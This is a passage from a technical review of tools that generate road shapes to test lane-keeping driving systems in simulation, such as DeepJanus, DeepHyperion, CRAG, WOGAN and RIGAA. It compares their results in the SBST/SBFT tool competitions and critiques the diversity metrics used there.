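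Humeniuk and colleagues also report that searching with two scores gives a more varied set of roads than searching with deviation alone. This is better than Müller's result from multiplying uniqueness into a single score. In a multiplied score, a slightly larger deviation can outweigh a loss of uniqueness, but NSGA-II keeps a very unusual road even if its deviation is modest.

### Pairs of roads on either side of a failure

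DeepJanus uses the same NSGA-II algorithm to find its pairs of nearly identical roads, where the car passes on one and fails on the other. Riccio and Tonella call the collection of these pairs the frontier of behaviours. The frontier's location is meant to help testers judge whether the failures matter, since failures are harmless if they occur only on roads that nobody would build.

DeepJanus starts from seed roads on which the car stays in its lane. It copies each seed and mutates one copy to form a pair. Each later mutation moves one control point in one of the two roads.

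The score for closeness to the frontier multiplies the margins of the two roads in a pair. A road's margin is the lane-distance score that Deeper uses, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. Lower scores are better, and any pair with one pass and one failure gets the best possible score, −1. Margins of 0.5 and 0.2 metres give 0.1, and so do margins of −0.5 and −0.2, so a pair that fails badly scores no better than a pair that passes comfortably. This score therefore guides the search back to the frontier, whereas a usual fitness function would keep guiding it towards worse failures.

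The other score mainly rewards variety between pairs and gives only a small weight to similarity within a pair. DeepJanus stores the results in an archive, adding a new pair if it is far enough from its nearest neighbour there. Otherwise, it keeps whichever of the two pairs has more similar roads. It also replaces up to two of its 12 pairs in a generation with new ones, preferring seeds that have not yet led to anything in the archive.

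Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus ten times in BeamNG on each of two versions of DAVE-2, a good one trained on 30 varied roads and a poor one trained on a single wavy road. Their standard for a reasonable road was American highway guidelines, which call for a bend radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at 15 miles per hour, the cars' speed. This is almost exactly the radius at the curvature limit of 0.07 that several other tools use.

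Only 1 of the 142 failing roads on the good network's frontier met the guideline, and by less than half a foot, compared with 56 of 229 for the poor network. DeepJanus therefore separated a well-trained network from a badly trained one, using roads that a developer can look at. Riccio and Tonella also showed crowdworkers 100 pairs of roads, one from each network's frontier, with two workers judging each pair. Both workers thought the poor network's road was easier to drive in 79 pairs, and both thought the good network's road was easier in 9.

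They also measured how far each frontier lies from a straight road. The good network's frontier was significantly farther away for the passing roads, but for the failing roads the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). This measure therefore separates the networks less clearly than the guideline does.

A car can take tighter bends than the guideline allows. On the roads where the good network failed, the tightest bend had an average radius of 11.4 metres. With the friction coefficient of 0.8 used earlier, a car can take that bend at about 34 km/h, and these cars drove at 24 km/h. The network therefore failed on bends that a competent driver could take, even if road engineers would avoid them. Whether that counts as a fault depends on where the car will drive.

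The road experiment compares two networks but does not include another test generator for comparison. The tool that Riccio and Tonella used as a baseline on handwritten digits alters single images, so it cannot test a car that is driving.

### Filling a map of road and driving features

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) searches for tests to fill a grid, called a feature map, whose axes are two properties of a test, such as the number of turns in the road and how much the steering varied. Each cell holds the worst-scoring drive found so far with those properties. The map shows a developer which kinds of road the car handles, which it does not, and which the search never reached.

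DeepHyperion uses the MAP-Elites algorithm. It generates 40 random seed roads, runs them, and picks the 24 that lie furthest apart on the map. It then mutates the road in a randomly chosen filled cell, runs the new road and works out which cell it belongs to. The new road takes that cell if the cell is empty or holds a drive with a better margin than the new one. The main difference from the loop shown earlier is that a road's score does not affect how often the program selects it for mutation. The score only determines which road keeps a cell, so a road in an unusual cell survives even if it is easy.

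To choose the axes, four of the researchers labelled 440 random roads by hand for smoothness, complexity and range of directions. They picked the measurements that correlated best with the labels: the tightest bend radius, the number of turns sharper than 5 degrees, and the number of compass directions the road covers. The correlations were moderate, between 0.58 and 0.66. Two further measurements, the variation in steering angle and the car's average distance from the lane centre, describe the driving.

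Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion and DeepJanus on DAVE-2 in BeamNG, with ten runs of ten hours for each tool and each pair of axes. DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures per run, depending on the axes, and DeepJanus found 5.2. Much of this gap arises because DeepJanus is designed to store a pair only if it differs enough from the others.

The number of cells with a failure is a fairer measure, and DeepHyperion's lead is smaller on it. With the two driving measurements as axes, its failures filled 53 cells, about ten times as many as DeepJanus's. With the least favourable axes, they filled about 10. Every choice of axes gave at least 140 failures, so those cells held an average of 13 or more each, which means many of the failures were similar. The 53-cell result needs a caveat because one of its axes is the car's average distance from the lane centre, and bad driving spreads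 out along that axis almost by definition.

A bigger doubt about all of these failures is that most are probably on bends tighter than the highway guideline allows. DeepHyperion checks that a road's start and end differ, that it stays inside the map and that it does not cross itself, but it sets no limit on how sharply the road may turn. The network under test had nearly the same training as Riccio and Tonella's good one, with 30 random roads, the same speed and the same number of training rounds. On the good network's frontier, DeepJanus found only one road within the guideline. Zohdinasab and colleagues do not report the share of failures on such tight bends, though their feature map could show it, since bend radius is one of the axes.

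DeepAtash, a later tool from the same line of work, focuses the search on a chosen region of the map instead of trying to fill all of it, which suits a developer who already knows which kind of road concerns them.

### How much of this is mutation?

Several of these tools also recombine roads, and papers that call them mutation-based or genetic do not always make clear how much mutation and recombination each contribute.

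| Tool | What a mutation changes | Recombination |
|---|---|---|
| AsFault | Replaces one segment | Yes, of roads (join) and of networks (merge) |
| AmbieGen | Swaps two segments or changes one value | Yes, at a rate of 1 |
| Deeper, evolutionary versions | Moves one control point along one axis | Yes, at a rate of 0.3 |
| Deeper, particle swarm version | Nothing | No |
| DeepJanus | Moves a control point in one road of a pair | No |
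| DeepHyperion | Moves control points slightly | No |

The particle swarm version of Deeper searches from the same seeds as the others, but it is the only one without a mutation step. Each road instead moves partly in the direction it was already moving, partly towards its own best earlier version and partly towards the best road in the population.

In AsFault, only recombination can create road networks with intersections, because the random generator produces single roads and mutation cannot combine them. Switching on this merge operator raised Müller's failure count from 47 to 98. Deeper uses a low recombination rate because recombination contributed little. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion are the clearest examples of generating roads by mutation alone, and neither has a random-mutation baseline.

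### What mutation is good for, and where it gets stuck

The main argument for mutation is that a road on which the car almost left its lane is a better starting point than a random one, provided that similar roads get similar scores. AmbieGen found 14 failures and random search found 9, which supports this argument, though the gain is modest and comes from mutation and recombination together.

Mutation also needs no training data, so it can start with one road and one result, whereas a learned generator must first be trained on many simulated roads. This advantage shrinks if the seeds take a long time to produce. Deeper's population included roads from a five-hour search, which Moghadam and colleagues added because quickly generated random seeds had not worked well enough.

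The third argument is that a slightly changed plausible road should still be plausible. Roseboom takes this furthest in *Automated testing for self-driving cars using real-world roads*, extracting roads from Google Maps and combining them with a multi-objective genetic algorithm. But roads can become less plausible over many generations. DeepJanus started from roads that the car could drive and moved control points by small amounts, yet 141 of the 142 failing roads it found for the good network broke the highway guideline. A tester who wants realistic roads needs an explicit limit on curvature, since the seed roads do not limit it.

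The argument against mutation is that it keeps finding similar roads. Müller's evolved roads were less varied than random ones, and one version of Klück and colleagues' Bézier generator mostly returned the same road. If a car fails on five copies of the same hairpin, the developer learns about only one weakness. Archives, feature maps and two-goal selection all reduce the problem, but each requires simulating roads that look less promising.

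The seeds also limit which failures a search can find. Müller gives the example of a car that gathers speed on a long straight and then enters a bend too fast. DeepJanus and DeepHyperion start with ten control points placed 25 metres apart, and their mutations only move points, so a road cannot grow much beyond 225 metres. However long they run, they cannot find a failure that needs a 300-metre straight. AsFault can, because it can replace a short segment with a long one.

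## Generating roads from parameter tables and learned models

Some generators take their candidate roads from a table of road shapes, a state machine, or a neural network trained on hard or valid roads, rather than from seeds. Most of them still use evolutionary search at some stage. They also differ in whether simulator results affect the next road.

### CRAG: covering a table of road shapes

Arcaini and Cetinkaya, who had both worked on Frenetic, built CRAG on the same curvature encoding. Biagiola and colleagues describe the encoding as a table of parameters that sets the lengths and curvatures of a road. According to Biagiola and Klikovits, CRAG first uses combinatorial testing to choose a rough road configuration, then uses a search to sample exact roads within it.

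Combinatorial testing is an older technique for programs with too many settings to try every combination. *ComOpT* (2021) applies it to driving scenarios using k-way coverage, which requires that for any k categories, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. If k is 2 and the categories are weather, road type and the car's action, the tests must include every pairing of weather with road type, weather with action, and road type with action, but need not include every triple. ComOpT also lets the tester exclude impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road.

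The same idea works for road shapes. Suppose a road has four segments, and each is a left bend (L, curvature 0.02 to 0.07), nearly straight (S, −0.02 to 0.02) or a right bend (R, −0.07 to −0.02). There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine roads can cover every pair of shapes for any two segments.

| Road | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | L | L |
| 2 | L | S | S | S |
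| 3 | L | R | R | R |
| 4 | S | L | S | R |
| 5 | S | S | R | L |
| 6 | S | R | L | S |
| 7 | R | L | R | S |
| 8 | R | S | L | R |
| 9 | R | R | S | L |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of levels. This takes at least nine roads, because two segments alone have nine combinations. The reduction in tests grows quickly with road length. Thirteen segments have 1,594,323 combinations, but 15 roads can cover every pair of levels. At 40 seconds per road, simulating those 15 takes ten minutes, while simulating every combination would take two years.

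Each row still has to become a specific road. Row 2 might become the curvatures 0.05, 0.01, −0.01 and 0 in one draw and 0.03, 0, 0.02 and −0.01 in the next. Some draws are invalid. For example, if each segment is 25 metres long, row 1 is a 100-metre left bend, which would turn through a full circle and cross itself at a constant curvature above about 0.063.

Pair coverage also misses some triples. No road in the table has two straights followed by a left bend, although road 5 has two straights followed by a right bend. A car that gathers speed on a straight and enters left bends too fast could pass all nine tests. Covering every triple would include this combination but would take 27 roads.

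Coverage also has gaps within the ranges, since the program tests a covered pair only at the curvatures it happens to draw. Nearly identical roads can get very different scores, so the score of one road is weak evidence about the rest of its row. CRAG's second level is meant to deal with this. Biagiola and Klikovits say it aims to find roads on which the car leaves its lane, which suggests that simulator results guide the choice of exact roads, while the table determines which configurations CRAG has to visit.

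The main advantage of a parameter table is that a tester can state what the tests have covered, even if the car never fails. A mutation search that finds no failures supports a much vaguer claim, because nobody chose in advance which roads it would reach. But covering the table is useful only if differently shaped roads make the car drive differently. In *Does road diversity really matter in testing automated driving systems?*, Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) treat this link as an assumption that needs checking, although the literature tends to take it for granted.

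In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) applied both approaches to automated driving functions. Combinatorial testing reached the highest coverage and, when the required combinations were large enough, found every kind of failure in the study. Search-based testing also found different kinds of failure, depending on its coverage. The researchers conclude that the approaches seem complementary, which fits CRAG's design of using one inside the other.

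### EvoMBT: roads as paths through a state machine

EvoMBT also starts from a hand-written model, an extended finite state machine. A finite state machine is a set of states with permitted moves between them, and an extended one adds variables and conditions on the moves. In *EvoMBT*, Ferdous and Hung argue that such a model lets testers ignore detail in systems with very fine-grained interactions, such as computer games and cars.

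A simple road model could be a state machine whose state is the road's heading, in 12 steps of 30 degrees, with variables that hold the current position. From each state, the road can continue for 20 metres, either straight ahead or after turning 30 degrees left or right. A move is allowed only if it ends on the map. Every path through the model is then a road that stays on the map and has no overly sharp turns, and a further condition could forbid crossings. EvoMBT builds validity into its model in this way, and all of its roads in the 2023 contest were valid.

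EvoMBT searches for roads that cover the model, for example by using every permitted move at least once. This needs no simulator, so the car's performance on one road does not affect the choice of the next. But a small model is soon fully covered. The example has 12 × 3 = 36 moves, and a handful of roads could use them all. After that, the coverage criterion cannot distinguish between new roads, even if many failures remain to be found.

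EvoMBT's competition results fit this. *EvoMBT at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) reports good effectiveness and efficiency but says diversity needs improvement. In *EvoMBT at the SBFT 2023 Tool Competition*, Ferdous, Hung and colleagues (2023) report several out-of-bounds failures and fourth place among six tools. Swat, the 2021 tool that builds valid roads one stretch at a time, had a similar problem. Its valid roads did not expose enough faults, so *SWAT tool at SBST* proposes adding a genetic algorithm.

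### WOGAN: imitating the roads that scored high

WOGAN learns during testing which roads are hard, and needs no prior training data. It first simulates about 60 random roads, roughly a fifth of the number it can run in two hours, then trains three small neural networks on the results.

The generator turns ten random numbers into five curvatures, which make a road with six points. The critic scores these generated roads and a batch of roads that the car has already driven. It is trained to make the two groups' scores as far apart as possible, while the generator is trained to close the gap. The gap is an estimate of the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance the generated roads would have to move to match the driven ones. The third network, the score predictor, uses a road's curvatures to estimate how much of the car will leave the lane.

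The scores affect the critic only through the choice of roads in the batch. WOGAN favours high-scoring roads when it fills the batch, and does so more strongly as the run goes on, so the generator learns to make roads that resemble the hardest ones so far.

The score predictor helps decide which of the generator's roads to simulate. It is not used to train the generator either. The program discards invalid roads and compares each valid road's predicted score with a threshold that starts at 1 and falls by 5% with every valid candidate. If the predictions are all around 0.6, the threshold reaches that level at the tenth candidate. The program simulates the first road that meets the threshold, adds its true score to the training data, and retrains all three networks. Each run therefore changes both which roads the generator imitates and which ones the predictor selects.

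Peltomäki and colleagues compared WOGAN with random search and a modified version of Frenetic. Each tool tested BeamNG.AI, without a speed limit, in 20 two-hour runs. They counted a road as failing if more than 95% of the car left the lane. They measured diversity as the median distance between pairs of failing roads, based on the roads' turning angles.

| | Random search | WOGAN | Frenetic |
|---|---|---|---|
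| Roads simulated | 338 | 254 | 201 |
| Failures | 8.7 | 31.3 | 21.5 |
| Failures per 100 roads | 2.6 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| Diversity of failures | 16.4 | 11.5 | 16.9 |

WOGAN clearly beats random search. It also found more failures than Frenetic, but more than half of that lead comes from simulating more roads. WOGAN's roads take less time to drive because they have six points, while Frenetic's start with about 20. Frenetic's roads also had a higher average score after the random phase, 0.65 against 0.50.

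WOGAN found the least varied failures of the three, although Frenetic's longer roads have an advantage on this measure. At the random-search failure rate, 60 random roads contain only one or two failures, so the generator begins by imitating those and a few near misses. New roads like them also tend to fail and enter the training data, which makes the next batch even more uniform.

In the extreme case, known as mode collapse, a generator returns nearly the same output whatever random numbers it receives. Wasserstein training makes this less likely, but it cannot add kinds of failure that are missing from the batch. Peltomäki and colleagues suggest starting with more varied roads or, as Frenetic does, applying special mutations to failing roads.

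*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, a later paper on WOGAN, defines the ideal generator as one that draws uniformly from all failing tests. A generator that always returned the same failing road would have a perfect failure rate but be useless. On benchmarks that included lane keeping, samples from the trained generators were typically as diverse as random samples and scored much closer to failure. This is consistent with the 2022 result, which measured the roads that WOGAN ran while it was still learning. The later paper also points out that, unlike with mutation, a tester can keep the trained generator, draw new roads from it for a field trial, or retrain it after a change to the driving software. A particular sample may still not make the car fail.

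Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*, report that roughly half of WOGAN's roads in that contest were invalid. Random curvature lists produce valid roads about as often, so the networks seem to have learned very little about validity. Peltomäki and colleagues explain that a road is either valid or not, so the networks have no smooth measure of how close an invalid road came to being valid. Imitating hard roads may produce even more invalid ones, because the sharpest bends are closest to the limit. This matters little in practice, since WOGAN can check a road itself before proposing it.

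In the contest, WOGAN found about 330 failures of BeamNG.AI but only about three of DAVE-2, which drives more slowly. Peltomäki and colleagues blame their choice of score, the share of the car outside the lane. For DAVE-2 this was close to zero on most random roads, so the networks had almost nothing to learn from. The researchers think they should have used a distance score instead.

### RIGAA: learning to build starting roads

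*Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) presents RIGAA, which keeps AmbieGen's evolutionary search but replaces part of its random starting population with roads built by a reinforcement learning agent. The agent is a program that tries actions and adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Each action adds one segment to a road and sets the segment's type, length and turning angle.

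Most of the agent's reward is the largest deviation of AmbieGen's simplified car. The agent earns more if the new segment makes the road harder, the deviation passes a set threshold, or the agent uses a length or angle for the first time. It loses 50 points for an invalid road, which also ends the attempt. In early trials the agent kept repeating one sequence of segments, so Humeniuk and colleagues changed a training setting to encourage more random choices.

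Training the agent took 2.5 million steps. A 40-second simulation at each step would have taken more than three years in total, so the training doesn't use the simulator. The trained agent generates 40% of the starting roads, and a random generator produces the rest. NSGA-II then evolves these roads using scores from running the system under test in BeamNG.tech.

The agent's roads were much harder than random ones even before any evolution. On average, 66% of the car left the lane at the worst point, against 35% on random roads. The agent's roads were also less varied, with a diversity of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.96 for random roads. Humeniuk and colleagues tried five shares of agent-built roads from 20% to 100%, scoring the roads with the simplified car, and found no meaningful differences.

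RIGAA, AmbieGen and Frenetic each had two hours on BeamNG.AI, with at least ten runs per tool. RIGAA found 25.7 failures on average, AmbieGen 20.6 and Frenetic 14.0, and the failures of all three were about equally spread out. The version of AmbieGen in this test also used simulator scores, so it differed from RIGAA only in its starting population, which makes RIGAA's gain of about five failures credible.

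The experiment doesn't show whether the learning was necessary. Humeniuk and colleagues could instead have generated many random roads, scored them with the simplified car and started the search from the best ones. In another of their experiments, the simplified car scored 65,000 roads in about 45 minutes, so screening 1,000 would take under a minute. The two hours also don't include the agent's training time, just as they don't include Deeper's five-hour seed search, although one trained agent can serve many runs. The agent seems to give the search a head start more than help it reach harder roads, since the hardest road found after two hours was about equally hard with and without it.

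An earlier study found that combining reinforcement learning with search beat random testing of a driving system. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) replicated the study but removed a confounding factor in how it handled collisions, and the advantage over random testing disappeared. That work concerned driving scenarios, not road shapes, and RIGAA's test involved no collisions, but a single favourable experiment is still not conclusive.

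### AmbieGenVAE: mutating a code instead of a road

AmbieGenVAE again uses mutation, but applies it to the output of a neural network. Humeniuk and Khomh (2024), in *AmbieGenVAE at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*, use a variational autoencoder, which has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a road into a list of numbers, called its code, with some random noise added, and the decoder rebuilds the road from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. A tester can then draw random numbers from that distribution, and the decoder will usually turn them into a road like those in the training data. The space of possible codes is called the latent space.

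Autoencoders often compress their input, but Humeniuk and Khomh made the code as long as the list of curvatures to keep the reconstruction error low. The code makes mutation more useful because changing one of its numbers can shift several curvatures together, in a way that resembles the variation among the training roads, whereas changing one curvature directly leaves the others as they were.

The 10,000 training roads are the final populations of 50 runs of a genetic algorithm. Humeniuk and Khomh had the algorithm select for sharp bends without a simulator and remove near-duplicates in every generation. The search over codes starts from 40 random codes, recombines and mutates them, decodes each into a road, and scores the road in the simulator by the share of the car that leaves the lane. This search does not change the decoder.

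In the 2024 contest the tool found on average 49 failures of BeamNG.AI and two of DAVE-2. The training data, a set of roads chosen for curvature, may explain part of the difference. Sharp bends are a good way to make BeamNG.AI fail at its higher speed, but DAVE-2 drives slowly enough for the tyres to hold even on the tightest bend that these tools usually allow. DAVE-2 fails when it misjudges an image, and roads chosen for curvature are not especially suited to causing that. Because the decoder is fixed, the search is also unlikely to reach any type of road missing from the 10,000 training roads, whatever the simulator scores.

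### Language and diffusion models

Large generative models have so far influenced traffic tests more than road shapes. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies, selected from about 1,300 search results up to October 2025. The recent ones mostly produce whole scenes, with moving traffic, video or scripts that a simulator can run. Some use language models to write a scenario from a description, and others use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a scene remains. UMGen (2025) uses a single model to generate the map, the car's own motion and the surrounding traffic, so the road is one of several outputs.

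This division is reasonable because a lane-keeping road can be described with five to about 20 numbers, which networks small enough to train on a desktop computer can handle. Large models are more useful for scenarios where many road users interact.

Using a language model also brings back the problem of invalid tests. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model can write a scenario that reads well but contains movements no vehicle could make. Models trained on recorded driving produce output that looks realistic, but dangerous events are rare in the recordings, so a tester has to steer the model towards them.

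A second method named CRAG, unrelated to the road generator, does this. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) steers a model of vehicle motion towards risky combinations. In 1,000 simulated runs of one-way traffic, starting from recorded highway situations, it produced the requested sideswipe collisions in 14.7% and 11.0% of cases, against 1.2% and 0.7% for the baseline. These rates measure how well a tester can produce a chosen kind of crash, not how many faults are found in a driving system.

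## How road generators compare on failures, validity and diversity

Most comparisons of road generators come from researchers who test their own tool against someone else's. The main exceptions are the four contests that the SBFT workshop (SBST until 2022) ran from 2021 to 2024. The organisers ran every entrant several times because the generators make random choices.

### The settings

*SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used only one driving program, BeamNG.AI. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) added DAVE-2.

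| Contest | Tools | Time per run | BeamNG.AI: speed limit, OOB tolerance, runs | DAVE-2: speed limit, OOB tolerance, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, short | 5 | 2 h | 70 km/h, 0.85, 10 | – |
| 2021, long | 5 | 5 h | no limit, 0.95, 5 | – |
| 2022 | 6 | 1 h generating, 2 h driving | 70 km/h, 0.85, 10 | 35 km/h, 0.10, 10 |
| 2023 | 6 | 3 h | 70 km/h, 0.85, 6 | 25 km/h, 0.10, 5 |
| 2024 | 3 | 3 h | 70 km/h, 0.85, 6 | 25 km/h, 0.10, 6 |

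The 2022 contest counted driving time in simulated seconds, so a slow computer did not reduce the number of tests. In 2023 and 2024, each tool had three hours of real time in total. The simulated clock largely explains how AmbieGen could find 90 failures per run, which seemed like too many for two hours of driving. AmbieGen produced about 495 valid roads per run, which works out to 15 simulated seconds or less per road, and the car failed on about 18% of them.

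The generators also differed widely in speed during the separate hour allowed for generation. WOGAN proposed about 2,600 roads in two minutes, while EvoMBT took 52 minutes to propose 27.

### Failures per valid road

The number of failures per 100 valid roads is a better measure of how well a tool chooses roads than the number per 100 proposed roads, because invalid roads take almost no test time. The table below gives this rate for tools with published failure counts. The counts for 2022 come from Peltomäki and colleagues, and those for later years come from the contest reports by Biagiola and colleagues and Biagiola and Klikovits. All numbers are averages per run.

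| Year and tool | BeamNG.AI: valid roads | Failures | Per 100 valid | DAVE-2: valid roads | Failures | Per 100 valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 WOGAN | 1,146 | 330.3 | 28.8 | 840 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| 2022 AmbieGen | 495 | 90.4 | 18.3 | 386 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| 2023 CRAG | 266 | 43.3 | 16.3 | 129 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 2023 RIGAA | 305 | 30.3 | 9.9 | 178 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 2023 WOGAN | 399 | 22.8 | 5.7 | 278 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
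| 2023 EvoMBT | 295 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 161 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2023 RoadSign | 220 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 102 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2023 Spirale | 341 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 187 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2024 OptAngle | 360 | 167.2 | 46.5 | 242 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 2024 AmbieGenVAE | 332 | 48.8 | 14.7 | 223 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 CRAG | 305 | 41.2 | 13.5 | 198 | 16.8 | 8.5 |

The ranking can depend on whether failures are counted per test or per valid road. In 2023 WOGAN ran 735.5 tests on BeamNG.AI, 54.2% of them valid, and found 3.1 failures per 100 tests, compared with EvoMBT's 4.6. Per 100 valid roads, WOGAN found 5.7 failures and ranks ahead of EvoMBT. CRAG, which ran 278.2 tests, 95.7% of them valid, leads on both measures.

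The share of valid roads a tool generates is a poor predictor of how many failures it will find. In 2023, every road EvoMBT generated was valid, yet WOGAN found more failures. In the 2021 two-hour setting, Frenetic had the lowest share of valid roads (74%) and Swat the highest (96%). Frenetic and GABExploit, a version of the Bézier generator, each found at least ten times as many failures as any other tool. Swat, Deeper and the other Bézier version averaged fewer than two failures per run. Frenetic's count was steady from run to run, unlike GABExploit's.

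Rates from different contests are not comparable either. WOGAN's rate on BeamNG.AI fell from 28.8 in 2022 to 5.7 in 2023, with the same speed limit and tolerance. A partly different team entered it in 2023, and the organisers had moved to a newer version of the simulator. Either change could explain the drop. CRAG's count of DAVE-2 failures rose from 6.0 in 2023 to 16.8 in 2024. It ran about 50% more valid roads in 2024, and the car failed on nearly twice the share of them.

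### Three ways to measure diversity

Because repeated failures inflate the count, every contest also measured how different the failures were. Each compared only the 60 metres of road around a failure, 30 before it and 30 after, which keeps an irrelevant bend elsewhere on the road from making two identical failures look different. But a car at 70 km/h covers 30 metres in about 1.5 seconds, so the window can miss the long straight where the car gained too much speed.

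In 2021, Panichella and colleagues measured the diversity of failures by sparseness, the average distance from each failure to the most different failure in the same run. The distance between two failures is an edit distance between their stretches of road, roughly the number of changes that turn one list of segment angles into the other. Suppose a tool finds 99 failures on the same hairpin and one on a gentle curve at distance 10 from it. Each failure's most different failure is at distance 10, so the sparseness is 10, the same as if the tool had found one of each. Finding a new kind of failure halfway between the two would lower the score. Swat scored well on sparseness despite finding almost no failures.

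The 2022 contest replaced sparseness with a feature map. Its two axes were the number of directions the road covers, out of 36 10-degree sectors, and the standard deviation of the steering angle during the drive. Each axis had ten intervals, so the map had 100 cells. In 2023 the organisers added two more axes, the road's maximum curvature and the car's average position in its lane, which raised the number of cells to 10,000.

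A tool's score is its relative coverage, the number of cells its failures fill in one run divided by the number filled by any tool in any run. The score depends on who else entered, so scores from different years are not comparable. For example, a run that fills 40 cells when all runs together fill 320 scores 0.125, but it would score 0.10 if another entrant had filled 80 other cells. The score also depends on how much a tool's results vary between runs. A sole entrant would average only one sixth if no two of its six runs filled the same cell.

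In the ranking table of the 2023 contest report, the columns for the two driving programs, DAVE-2 and BeamNG.AI, appear to be swapped. The table lists WOGAN's coverage on DAVE-2 as 0.064, although WOGAN found only 0.4 failures per run there. It lists CRAG's as 0.138, which is above the top of the report's own plot for DAVE-2. Swapping the columns back removes both contradictions, and coverage then ranks the six tools in the same order as their failure counts on both programs. The final ranking doesn't change, because the final score adds the two columns, but WOGAN's third place then comes from BeamNG.AI, not from DAVE-2 as the report says.

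The corrected numbers also show that the 2023 map hardly measured diversity. On DAVE-2, dividing the average failure count of each of the six tools by 71 reproduces its coverage to three decimal places. For example, 6.0 gives 0.085 for CRAG and 4.2 gives 0.059 for RIGAA. The tools found 73 failures in total, so nearly every failure seems to have had its own cell. With 10,000 cells in the grid, counts and coverage would match about as closely for any 73 failures that were not near-copies, so the match is weak evidence for Biagiola and colleagues' conclusion that the failures were quite diverse.

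Biagiola and Klikovits added a clustering measure in 2024, which sorts failures into a small number of groups. They pooled the failures of all tools and runs, compressed the four features into two dimensions, and grouped the points with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of K centres. They chose K by how cleanly the groups separated. A tool's cluster coverage is the share of the K groups in which it has at least one failure. Its entropy measures how evenly its failures spread over them:

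E = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K) / log₂ K

where p₁ is the share of the tool's failures in group 1, and so on. With four groups and 40 failures, an even split gives an entropy of 1. A split of 37, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.25, although both tools cover all four groups. Entropy takes no account of how many failures there are. Three failures in three different groups score 0.79, while 130 failures split 100, 10, 10 and 10 score 0.57.

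The final diversity score for each driving program was half the feature-map coverage plus a quarter each of cluster coverage and entropy. These weights are misleading because the three parts have very different sizes. CRAG's score of 0.29 on BeamNG.AI consists of 0.055 from the feature map, 0.06 from cluster coverage and 0.17 from entropy, so entropy supplied more than half of the score with only a quarter of the weight.

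### Each tool in 2024 led on some measure

| 2024 | BeamNG.AI failures | BeamNG.AI diversity | DAVE-2 failures | DAVE-2 diversity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

OptAngle found 167 failures of BeamNG.AI and CRAG found 41, but OptAngle's failures filled about half as many cells of the feature map. Even if each of CRAG's failures had its own cell, OptAngle's would fill only about 19, or roughly nine failures per cell. Most of OptAngle's failures are therefore repeats for a developer who wants to know what is wrong with BeamNG.AI.

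AmbieGenVAE scored higher than CRAG on all three diversity measures for BeamNG.AI, but only by 0.01 overall, which means little after six runs. CRAG won the contest on DAVE-2, where it found more than five times as many failures as either rival. The other tools had low diversity scores there mostly because they rarely made the car fail, and a tool with three failures cannot fill many groups.

The 2022 ranking also depended on the scoring rule. WOGAN found over three times as many failures of BeamNG.AI as AmbieGen, but it covered about 46% of the cells reached by at least one tool, against AmbieGen's 58%. Peltomäki and colleagues attributed part of this gap to WOGAN's roads all starting northward, which they thought the contest's measure penalised. That effect should be small under the organisers' definition, because the measure counts how many directions a road covers, and rotating the whole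 road barely changes the count.

The overall 2022 score gave 60% of its weight to diversity, 20% to the share of valid roads and 20% to the speed of proposing roads. WOGAN received 0.148 points for speed, while every other tool received 0.001 or less. Those points secured it second place. Without them, its total over both driving programs would fall from 0.78 to 0.48, below FreneticV's 0.75. Validity points also put EvoMBT ahead of AdaFrenetic on DAVE-2. EvoMBT scored 0.000 for diversity but 0.200 overall, entirely for proposing 22 valid roads, while AdaFrenetic scored 0.008 for diversity and 0.044 overall.

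Diversity deserves the most weight, but a single score that mixes it with speed and validity can reward a tool that finds nothing.

### Mutation, parameter tables and learned models

Tools that mutate roads did best in the early contests. Frenetic, which mutates lists of curvatures, led in 2021, and AmbieGen, which mutates and recombines road segments, won in 2022. CRAG, which combines a table of road shapes with a search for exact roads, won in 2023 and 2024. WOGAN, RIGAA and AmbieGenVAE, which each have a learned component, came second in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively.

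These results do not show that covering a table beats mutation, or that either beats learning, because the tools differ in encoding, search, score and speed. Some of the pattern may also reflect who built the tools, since the teams differ and Arcaini and Cetinkaya worked on both Frenetic and CRAG. The entrants also changed each year, and no contest included CRAG alongside AmbieGen or FreneticV.

To measure what one part of a generator contributes, an experiment must change that part and keep the rest. CRAG could keep its table but draw the exact roads at random, and the drop in failures would measure what its search contributes. It could also keep the search but pick rows of the table at random, and the drop in diversity would measure what the coverage rule contributes. Contests compare finished programs from different teams, so they cannot isolate parts this way. None of the four reports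 includes results for a plain random generator either, so they do not show how much each tool improves on random generation.

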